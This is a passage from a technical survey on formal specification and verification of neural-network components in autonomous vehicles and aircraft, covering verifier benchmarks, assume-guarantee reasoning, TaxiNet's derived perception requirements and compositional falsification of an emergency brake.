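Machine learning developers state requirements as quantities, such as accuracy or average cost, but the composition rule from the first section needs a guarantee that either holds or does not. Seshia (2021) says in the talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* that yes-or-no specifications are easier to compose, while quantitative ones are more flexible and suit optimisation.

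A detector may be called "99% accurate" because it misses a pedestrian in 1% of the frames that show one. At ten frames a second, with pedestrians in view for an hour in total, it will miss them in 360 of 36,000 frames. If the misses are spread evenly, each lasts a tenth of a second, and tracking software can easily fill each gap. If the misses are consecutive, the detector detects no pedestrians for 36 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 500 metres. The errors may also cluster by type of person. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user can still score 99%.

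To prove that the brake stops the car in time, an engineer needs a bound on the longest gap in detection, which the 99% figure doesn't provide. A usable guarantee would be that the detector never misses a pedestrian within 80 metres for more than two frames in a row, which is either true or false of any single drive.

One requirement in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* caps the detector's miss rate at 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres. Another allows at most one miss within 80 metres in 99% of all five-frame sequences. If misses occur independently, the second requirement is much stricter, because a detector with a 7% miss rate would stay within the limit in only about 96% of sequences and would need a miss rate near 3% to reach 99%. The second requirement partly addresses clustered misses, but the 1% of sequences allowed to exceed the limit could still follow one another.

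### Retraining changes the module

After retraining, a higher average score can hide new errors, as it did with the disparity network. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and measures how common they are:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\big)$$

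The sum counts the flips among N test inputs with correct answers y. If an update corrects 5% of the answers and spoils 3%, accuracy rises by two percentage points, but any module that relied on the spoiled 3% now receives wrong answers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found such flips throughout text classification, even after very small changes to the training process.

If engineers have written down an assumption A that the network must satisfy, A remains valid however the network changes, and after retraining they only have to check the new version against it. Retraining invalidates anything they inferred from the old version's behaviour. It therefore adds verification work, but does serious damage only where observed behaviour was the sole basis for the requirement. People often cite retraining as a reason why learned modules lack specifications, but this confuses having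 to check a module again with having no requirement to check it against.

### How engineers write requirements in practice

Interviews suggest that engineers often base a learned module's specification on observed behaviour. Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, mainly in the Swedish car industry, between December 2021 and April 2022. Participants said engineers usually start from a goal, such as at most one collision in a billion hours, and divide it into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. They said this works for conventional parts but becomes very difficult for learned ones. One participant considered it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements at all.

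In practice, the participants begin with rough requirements, run the system through scenarios, and refine the requirements according to what they see. Modular verification needs the requirement to come before the module. The participants also had trouble choosing numbers. One asked whether it would be good enough for functional safety to recognise 99% of objects, or to find every object but have half of the detections be false. Another could work out roughly how accurate a function must be, but not how precisely annotators must draw bounding boxes to achieve that accuracy, because that depends on how the software in between works.

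One participant's team uses several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Each can then have a modest target that is easier to meet. This assumes that the detectors fail for different reasons, but a person hidden behind a van may be invisible to all of them.

For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. Participants described requirements documents that fall behind the software. Developers retrain a model or add an ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, but the documents keep the old accuracy thresholds or never mention the new ability. Saeeda and Abraham call this mismatch semantic drift. Both studies are small and recruited largely from the Swedish industry, so they are better evidence that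 these problems occur than of how common they are.

The developers of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, did write a full set of requirements, by making the problem very small. The road is a single lane through open countryside in clear daylight, with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. The developers did not have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, because the simulator has a catalogue of human figures and records which pixels belong to them.

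Even so, parts of the result are weak as a specification. The detector must be 93% accurate within 80 metres, a figure the developers took from a worked example in published safety guidance and then validated in tests. Another requirement is that the detector must perform as required in all situations within the operating conditions, which restates the goal. A third is that it must reject false alarms from objects that do not resemble the training data, which makes the dataset part of the specification again.

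Hu and colleagues took human vision as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect people's ability to recognise what is in it, it should not affect the network's either. About 2,000 people looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a change in brightness. The researchers scored the visible effect of each alteration from 0 to 1 and found the level t at which human accuracy dropped significantly. For frost, t was 0.84. The requirement is then

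$$m(f, P_{t}) \;\geq\; m(f, P)$$

where m is the accuracy of the network f, P the original images, and P_t the images altered by no more than t. A program can check this automatically. A second version asks only that the network's answers stay the same, and needs no labels.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the shortfalls were small. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1% with added noise, and this fails the requirement, which allows no drop.

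This method measures the limit on alterations instead of setting it arbitrarily, but it compares the network only with itself. In the researchers' illustration, a network that gets one picture in three right both before and after a change in brightness meets the accuracy requirement. The limits also depend on the type of image, and for frost on a set of low-resolution pictures t was only 0.61. Because m is an average, the requirement permits clustered errors, as a plain accuracy figure does.

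### Mining a specification

If people cannot write the specification, software might infer it. Researchers call this specification mining, and its value depends on what they mine.

One possible source of a specification is the network itself. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) describes earlier methods that record which of a network's neurons are active when it gives a particular answer and use these patterns as specifications. This is circular as a test of correctness. If a detector fails to detect wheelchair users, a specification mined from its behaviour will give "no detection" as the correct output for them, and the detector will pass.

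A mined description can still be useful if engineers treat it as a report of what the module does. They can compare a retrained network with it to find out what has changed. They can also use it as the module's guarantee in a proof about the whole system, if they show that it holds for all relevant inputs, not only the observed ones. If an accurate guarantee leaves out wheelchair users, the system proof would correctly fail.

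Deriving a specification from the labelled data avoids copying the network's faults. *AutoSpec* (2024) divides the input space into boxes, derives limits on the output from the examples in each box, and certifies a lower bound on each specification's accuracy. It describes this step as analogous to training a model. The method is limited in a similar way, because the specification has to generalise across gaps and wrong labels in the data, just as a network would.

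*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* takes its specifications from a third source, existing algorithms that do the same job as the network. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and experts can judge whether they make sense. They may inherit mistakes from the reference algorithms, but those mistakes do not come from the network under test. However, the method needs a trustworthy algorithm for the task, and none exists for finding pedestrians in images.

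### Modules that can be specified

Many controllers have reference algorithms, and for these the claim that a learned module has no specification is mostly wrong. Researchers have trained networks to choose the quality of a streamed video or to decide how fast a computer should send data. The inputs are a modest number of measured quantities, such as recent download speed, each with a name, a unit and a plausible range. An expert can require, for example, that the network not choose the highest quality when the connection is slow and little video is buffered. A rule like this covers infinitely many inputs, and each decision either obeys it or does not. An international competition for network verification tools includes expert-written specifications for both tasks. The ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, covered in the next section, are of the same kind.

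Partial specifications are available for many other modules. Seshia and colleagues list a range of properties that people can state formally, among them fairness and robustness to small changes in the input. Another is monotonicity:

$$\forall x_1,x_2:\quad x_1 \preceq x_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1)\preceq f(x_2)$$

If two loan applicants differ only in income, the network should not give the higher earner a lower rating. No single decision can break this rule, so a verifier has to consider pairs of applicants. The rule also does not determine who should get a loan, and a network that refuses everybody satisfies it.

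Perception modules can have partial specifications too. For example, developers can require a pedestrian detector to give the same answer when the image shifts one pixel to the right. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and cover what it leaves open with requirements for the training and test data. Developers can use the partial specification to guide training, to verify the finished network, and to check its outputs during operation.

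For the emergency brake, such rules would catch some faulty networks, but a detector that never reports a pedestrian would still pass the shift test. The requirement on the whole braking system is much easier to write, and Seshia and colleagues state it in one line that does not mention pixels or pedestrians.

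## What can be proved about the network alone

When engineers can write a specification for a learned module, even a partial one, they can give it to a neural network verifier. This program takes a network N, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The input condition usually gives a range for each input number. The verifier then looks for an input x that breaks the rule:

$$x \text{ satisfies } \phi_{in},\qquad y=N(x),\qquad y \text{ violates } \phi_{out}$$

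If the verifier shows that no such x exists, the rule holds for every point in the region, including those nobody tested. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample. It may also run out of time or memory before reaching either result.

### A proof by hand

Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function applied to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Take an invented network that receives two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and outputs a score y for how much they disagree:

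$$a_1=x_1-x_2,\quad a_2=x_2-x_1,\quad h_1=\text{ReLU}(a_1),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(a_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2$$

Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 1.2. The method that needs the least computation bounds one layer after another. Both a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is above 1.2, so it doesn't prove the rule. The bound is loose because it allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 together, which is impossible because each reading would have to be larger than the other.

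Splitting into cases removes the problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. In both cases y is at most 1, so the rule holds. If the limit were 0.8, the same split would lead to a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

Each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 such ReLUs could produce 2^300 cases. Guy Katz and colleagues, whose 2017 verifier Reluplex started much of this research, proved the problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

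Modern verifiers put off splitting by using better bounds. When a lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) is never above the straight line (a + 1)/2. Adding the two lines for h₁ and h₂ gives

$$y\;\le\;\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}\;=\;1$$

The readings cancel, so the verifier can prove the rule without splitting cases. In larger networks the lines leave gaps, and the verifier splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose. The most successful tools combine bounding with case splitting and run both on graphics processors, according to the report on an annual contest between verifiers, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

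### Robustness around a sample

The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. Given a sample input x and a small distance ε, it requires the network f to give the same answer for every input that close to x:

$$\forall x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

For images, ε = 1/255 typically allows each colour value of each pixel to change by one step on its 0–255 scale. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, say this property is popular because it remains well defined even when nobody can write down what the network should do. The verifier only compares the network's outputs near x with its output at x, so nobody has to define a pedestrian, for example.

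A detector that misses a wheelchair user in x, and in every slightly altered copy of x, is still locally robust. Developers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within ε. One set of networks in the 2026 competition was trained with a method designed to raise this figure. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for ε = 2/255. For a network trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

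These proofs cover only images within ε of a test image. Requiring the network's answer to stay the same within ε of every possible image would not help. A series of changes no larger than ε can turn any image into any other, so the network would have to give every image the same answer.

### Rules for a whole range of situations

ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, shows what verifiers can do with a better specification. Its advice comes from 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its position and heading, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks, one of which forbids "clear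 of conflict" when the other aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching.

Each rule covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in its range, not just a sample of them. Four rules apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. The first verifiers took anywhere from seconds to days and left some cases unresolved. In 2026, three verifiers resolved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the rule holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, where the network breaks the rule.

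*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) argues that such rules are possible here because the inputs are few and each has a known meaning. "Straight ahead" can be written as a range of one angle, but as the previous section explained, no range of pixel values in a camera image means the same thing. The proofs also take the five numbers produced by perception as given, so if a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give correct advice for a situation that the aircraft is not in.

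### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the questions came from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small networks, and α,β-CROWN answered 91% of the rest.

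| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | input-output rules | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | local robustness | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | local robustness | 45 | 80% |
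| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | local robustness | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | local robustness | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | local robustness | 18 | 100% |

Difficulty depends on more than size. VGGNet16, an image classifier designed in 2014, has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only a few pixels to change, which keeps the input region small. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and the additional kinds are harder to bound. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no verifier proved any network robust around any image.

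The percentages are a rough guide to ordinary use. The submitters of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer questions removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the sets are harder than a random sample. They also set a limit of 100 seconds per question.

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and answered 3,108 questions, although its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other tool. But that set contains almost no properties known to be false, so it is unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers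 to output proofs that other software can check.

### Splitting one network into parts

Modular reasoning can also work inside a network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which splits a network into consecutive parts so that each fits in a graphics card's memory. The output range of one part becomes the assumption for the next, as in the composition rule from the first section.

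The difficulty is finding a range that works for both sides of the cut. In the paper's example, the first part of a small network passes two numbers to the second part, whose first output must be larger than its second.

| Range for the two numbers | Proved for the first part? | Enough for the second part? |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, from rough bounds | yes | no |
| −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, a guess between the rough bounds and sampled values | no | not usable |
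| −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, the guess loosened | yes | yes |

CoVeNN guesses the range of values that the first part of the network can output by running that part on chosen inputs and widening the range it observes. When the verifier cannot confirm the guess, CoVeNN loosens it using the bounds the verifier did establish. On 140 robustness properties of seven networks, with up to 110 layers and 706,000 parameters, CoVeNN proved 95. The best verifier working on whole networks proved only 14, mostly because it ran out of memory on the others.

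CoVeNN makes larger networks verifiable but does not supply a missing specification. It needs the input and output conditions of the whole network before it starts, and it calculates the intermediate ranges from the network's behaviour. Like a specification mined from a network, these ranges describe what the network does, whether or not that is correct.

### Stating the input condition for images

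To write an input-output rule for a camera network, engineers need an input condition such as "every image that shows a pedestrian". CAMUS obtains it from a simulator, whose scene descriptions list where the pedestrians are. With s for the description and R(s) for the image, as in the previous section, one can require the perception network f to recover the description with an error of at most ε:

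$$\forall s\in S:\quad \|\,s-f(R(s))\,\|\le\varepsilon$$

Engineers can restrict the perception proof to the parts of s that matter, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. They can then verify the driving rules separately, on scene descriptions instead of images, and reuse the perception proof in countries with different traffic laws. Under the contract between the two modules, the planner must tolerate perception errors up to ε.

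Girard-Satabin and colleagues tested the idea on black-and-white images of up to 7 by 7 pixels. A white pixel was an obstacle, and the network had to raise an alert whenever one appeared in the lower half. One of four general-purpose logic solvers proved in 434 seconds that the network never missed an obstacle in the largest images. The other three ran out of time after an hour. By the paper's count, only 19,650 such images were possible, few enough to run the network on each. The experiment therefore shows that the formula can be written and solved, but not that this method can handle problems too large for exhaustive testing.

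Using a realistic simulator would also require translating R into logic, which the paper leaves to future work. The paper mentions a fatal crash in which a car's camera did not distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If a simulator cannot render a white truck against a bright sky realistically, a proof over all its scenes does not cover that case.

One benchmark in the competition avoids translating a simulator by using a second network to generate the images. This generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a car at that distance. The other network estimates the distance from the picture. The two are joined into one network with five inputs, so a verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. Because the generator is also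 learned, a proof covers only the pictures it can produce, and a counterexample may come from a faulty picture rather than a bad estimate.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network from the carmaker Audi without needing a simulator. The network reads camera images and outputs the next point and direction for the car to follow. One requirement was that it never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels, so they trained a small extra network, h, to recognise it from labelled examples. h reads the values of the neurons in one of the main network's late layers rather than the image.

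The verifier then ignores everything before that layer. With n for the neuron values there and g for the remaining layers, it tries to prove

$$\text{there is no } n\in\tilde S \text{ such that } h(n)=1 \text{ and } g(n) \text{ steers far left}$$

The set S̃ contains the neuron values considered possible. Cheng and colleagues derived it from the training data by recording the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and sometimes of the difference between neighbouring neurons. If one neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in that data, the proof assumes that they always stay in that range. A runtime monitor has to check this assumption on the road and raise a warning when a value falls outside the range.

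On data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved the rule about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends right, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, h did little better than chance. The late layers had probably discarded this information because the main network did not need it.

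Even a successful proof depends on h, which has no specification either. The proof leaves out images that show a right bend h fails to recognise. If such images occur with probability γ, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues also require that the main network behave safely on the training images that h gets wrong. Because γ must be estimated from data, the guarantee depends partly on measurement. The main network and h are also unlikely to make mistakes independently. Since h reads the main network's neurons, both will miss a bend that the early layers fail to register, perhaps because of snow. The main network may then steer the wrong way in the cases that the proof omits.

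### The embedding gap

Even when a network's inputs have clear meanings, a proof about the network may not apply to the program that uses it, because programs usually convert physical quantities before passing them to a network. Suppose a braking network takes a distance of d metres in the form n = (d − 30)/30, so that 0 metres becomes −1 and 60 metres becomes 1. An engineer wants to prove that it brakes for anything within 15 metres and gives the verifier the range 0 to 15. The verifier may well report a proof, but it will have checked values of n from 0 to 15, which correspond to distances from 30 to 480 metres. The engineer should have given it the range −1 to −0.5.

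*Vehicle* (2024) calls this mismatch between the two levels the embedding gap. Alberti and colleagues add a second cause, which is that most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks compute with rounded ones. In the competition, rounding meant that a counterexample very close to the limit could be valid in one program and invalid in another, so the 2026 organisers ran every counterexample through one fixed version of the same software.

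*Vehicle* describes a tool that lets engineers write the specification once, in the terms of the problem, such as metres. The tool turns the specification into a training objective for the network, queries for a verifier, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover, a program in which people build mathematical proofs that the computer checks. This applies the composition rule in full, since the verifier proves the network's contract and the theorem prover uses it as one step in a proof about the whole system. The paper's example is a toy car that a neural controller has to keep on the road. Later work used the same tool to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time.

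CAISAR, the platform from Alberti and colleagues, closes part of the gap by changing the network. Engineers write conversions such as (d − 30)/30 into the specification, and the platform can add them to the network as extra operations. It then passes the enlarged network to one of nine existing verifiers, which checks the conversion and the original network together. A specification can also cover several networks, as in one example that requires two networks with five inputs to give outputs within 0.125 of each other over the whole input range. After retraining a network, developers could use such a check to show that the new version stays close to the old one throughout that range, whereas a test set would compare them only at chosen points.

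When Alberti and colleagues wrote, the competition's standard format could not express properties involving several networks. A new version released in 2026 can express them, and every benchmark in that year's main track used both the old and new versions.

Both tools work only if someone can write down the conversion from the problem to the network's inputs. This is a line of arithmetic for a distance, but for a camera image it is the whole process by which a scene becomes a picture, the function R that CAMUS could encode only for images of 49 pixels. Instead, *Vehicle* suggests designing systems so that the safety-critical properties can be verified while the network optimises everything else.

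## Deriving the module's requirement from the system's

Seshia writes the requirement on the whole emergency brake as

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{dist}(\text{car},\text{obstacle})>\Delta\big)$$

where G means "at all times" and Δ is a minimum distance. Nobody has to define a car in terms of pixels to write this, so Seshia recommends starting from the specification of the whole system. Engineers also have models of the controller and the dynamics, which leaves the requirement on the network as the only unknown, and they can try to solve for it.

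An earlier attempt, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), started from the network. Its example was a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle was easy to write: if the network outputs "red", the speed falls to zero within three seconds. For the network, the paper proposed grouping similar training examples that share a label, then using a verifier to prove that the network gives that label throughout the region around each group. This had worked for 177 regions on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, although in 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong labels.

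An input outside every region has no guarantee. The 2018 paper also left open how the regional guarantees relate to the requirement on the whole car. Păsăreanu and colleagues answered that question in their 2023 study of the taxiing aircraft by deriving the network's requirement from the system's. The quotient operation from the first section does the same for contracts in general, and *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses it to set requirements for components still missing from a design.

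### Computing the weakest assumption

The method needs a safety property Φ and a finite model M₁ of the controller and the dynamics. M₁ leaves out M₂, the camera and its network, and instead accepts any estimate at any time, however wrong.

Păsăreanu and colleagues first check M₁ with perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state. A failure at this stage is a fault in the controller or the dynamics, which engineers can fix before they consider the network. The algorithm then has five steps:

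1. Add a failure state to M₁, and redirect to it every step that violates Φ.
2. Work backwards from failure. If the controller and dynamics can go from some state to failure before the network produces another estimate, the network can no longer prevent it, so that state counts as failed too.
3. Merge the states that an observer of the interface could not tell apart. If any of the merged states has failed, the whole group counts as failed.
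4. Permit everything in situations that M₁ never reaches.
5. Delete the failure state and every step that leads to it.

The result is a smaller model whose paths are the safe sequences of true states and estimates. This is the weakest assumption, A_w, and Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that

$$\forall M_2:\quad M_2\models A_w \iff M_1\parallel M_2\models\Phi$$

A camera and network satisfy A_w exactly when the whole system is safe with them in it. A_w is therefore strong enough to serve as the assumption in the composition rule, and it never rejects a safe network. A requirement that an engineer guessed, such as "the estimate must be within one metre", could be too weak to guarantee safety or so strict that it excludes safe networks.

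### The aircraft on the taxiway

The study applies this to TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a US defence research programme. A 24-layer network uses a camera image of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A rule-based controller steers according to these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because beyond that it would leave the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline, because beyond that it would be hard to manoeuvre.

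To make the model finite, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide each number into three ranges. The aircraft is in the middle third if it is within 2.7 metres of the centreline, and otherwise in the left or right third. It points straight ahead if its heading is within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline, and otherwise left or right. This gives nine possible estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

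| Command | Estimates that trigger it |
|---|---|
| go straight | middle third, pointing straight; left third, pointing right; right third, pointing left |
| turn left | right third, pointing straight; right third, pointing right; middle third, pointing right |
| turn right | left third, pointing straight; left third, pointing left; middle third, pointing left |

The dynamics determine what each command does from each true position. The aircraft starts in the middle third, pointing straight, and can reach seven of the nine positions without failing. The next table follows from the published model.

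| True position | After going straight | After turning left | After turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle, straight | middle, straight | left, pointing left | right, pointing right |
| left, pointing left | failure | failure | left, straight |
| left, straight | left, straight | failure | middle, pointing right |
| middle, pointing right | right, pointing right | middle, straight | failure |
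| right, pointing right | failure | right, straight | failure |
| right, straight | right, straight | middle, pointing left | failure |
| middle, pointing left | left, pointing left | failure | middle, straight |

Take an aircraft in the right third that points right. If it goes straight it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right it exceeds 35 degrees, so it has to turn left. Three of the nine estimates trigger that command. With s for the true position and ŝ for the estimate, the derived rule is

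$$s=(\text{right},\text{right})\;\Rightarrow\;\hat s\in\{(\text{right},\text{right}),\;(\text{right},\text{straight}),\;(\text{middle},\text{right})\}$$

Only the first of these estimates is correct. "Middle third, pointing right" could be wrong by more than 10 metres, but it is harmless because the controller still turns left. "Right third, pointing left" has the correct third but sends the aircraft straight off the taxiway. An accuracy score for the position estimate would therefore rank the dangerous answer above the harmless one.

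When the aircraft is in the middle third and points straight, all nine estimates are safe for that step, but a wrong turn there leaves fewer safe options on the next step.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call such rules local specifications, and a second algorithm extracts them from the failure paths. For each true position from which some estimates lead to failure, the rules require the network to output one of the other estimates. A network that satisfies all the local specifications also satisfies A_w. They are more practical than A_w, which applies to sequences, because developers can check them on single labelled pictures.

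These rules are only as good as the model of the aircraft, which is very coarse. The model counts a heading of 10 degrees to the left as straight, and an aircraft that holds this heading stays in its third forever, whereas a real aircraft would drift out of it. Extending the method to more realistic continuous dynamics remained future work.

### Using a requirement that nobody can prove

The theorem removes the need to guess the assumption, but Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption. They have shown only that the modelled aircraft is safe if the perception system meets A_w.

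Păsăreanu and colleagues propose several uses for the requirement that do not need a proof. Developers can run the network on sequences of simulated pictures and check whether its outputs form a permitted path. They can also test its output for single pictures against the local specifications, instead of requiring the true position as the usual test does. They can relax the training objective in the same way, so that the network does not have to learn distinctions that do not affect safety. The researchers left these experiments for later, although their industrial partner was already using the local specifications to work out requirements for the network.

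The requirement can also become a runtime monitor, which stops the aircraft when an estimate would take it off the permitted paths. But A_w refers to true positions, which the aircraft can only estimate with its camera, so the monitor has to work from the estimates alone.

The same algorithm can compute a requirement on estimates alone, but step 3 then merges more states, so the result is at least as strict and may permit no estimates at all. Suppose the aircraft could start either in the left third pointing left or in the right third pointing right. It would have to turn right in the first case and left in the second. Since no estimate is safe in both cases, the monitor would stop the aircraft before it moved.

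TaxiNet's monitor avoids this because the model has a known starting position and each command has only one result. The estimates determine the commands, so the history of estimates determines where the aircraft is. The monitor has seven states, one for each position in the table above. In such a predictable model, a program could steer the aircraft without a camera. On a real taxiway, wind or a slipping tyre would make the calculated position increasingly unreliable, and a monitor that allowed for this would have to be stricter.

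Computing the monitor was fast, even with much finer ranges for the distance from the centreline. The heading kept its three ranges throughout.

| Ranges for the distance | States in M₁ | States in the monitor | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.079 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.143 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The monitor grows in proportion to the number of ranges, while M₁ grows roughly with the square of that number. Going from 51 to 101 ranges multiplied the computation time by 28, so models that are much finer or have more variables could soon become too slow. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping the network's outputs by the decisions they lead to. The network's size does not affect the computation, because the network is not part of it.

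They then measured how often the monitor would intervene. They replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities from 11,108 pictures, a technique from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) that the next section explains. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never broke either limit, as the theorem predicts. But the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This probability rises much more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

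This happens with any constant risk of error. If the network had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a forbidden estimate at each step, the monitor would have stopped the aircraft in 63% of runs by step 1,000 and in over 99% by step 5,000. The guarantee is therefore that the aircraft stops before it leaves the taxiway, and with better perception it usually gets farther before stopping. Whether stopping is safe depends on the fallback, which a later section covers.

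A yes-or-no requirement also gives no measure of risk once the network violates it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to contracts in general. It reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of pictures taken in bright light and 53.87% of those taken in the dark. TaxiNet would fail a requirement that permits no dangerous error in both conditions, but an operator would want to know how much more dangerous it is to taxi in the dark.

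### Searching only where perception matters

Engineers can also use the system's requirement to decide where to search for the network's mistakes, without deriving a requirement for the network. Dreossi and colleagues used this method, called compositional falsification, to find the emergency brake's failures described in the first section.

They begin with two simplified systems that need no pictures. In one, the network recognises every obstacle, and in the other it is always wrong. They simulate both over the range of starting speeds and distances, and record where the car avoids a collision. Let U⁺ be the set of starts that are safe with perfect perception and U⁻ the set that are safe with perception that is always wrong. The starts worth searching are

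$$U_{\text{rou}}=U^{+}\setminus U^{-}$$

which Dreossi and colleagues call the region of uncertainty. A start outside U⁺ leads to a crash even when the network makes no mistakes, so it shows a limit of the brakes or a fault in the controller. A start in U⁻ is safe even though the network is wrong.

The next stage tests the network without simulating the car. A program generates road pictures for the distances in the region of uncertainty, varying the other car's distance, its position across the road, and the picture's brightness. Dreossi and colleagues ran each network on 1,000 such pictures, using a sequence that spreads the points more evenly than random choice. They then interpolated between the results to map where the network was likely to miss the other car. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training pictures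 had too few of them.

Finally, they put the missed pictures back into the full simulation at matching speeds and distances. A tool scored each run by how well it met the requirement. A positive score means the car avoided the obstacle, and a negative score means it did not. Four of the eight runs below are from the first section.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | AlexNet detected the car? | Score |
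|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | no | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | no | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | no | −24.38 |
| 27 | 45 | yes (other car at the side) | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | yes (other car at the side) | 12.41 |
| 24 | 35 | no | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | no | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | no | 9.93 |

If a missed picture does not cause a crash, as in the last three rows, the method updates the region and searches again until it finds a failure or uses up its computing budget.

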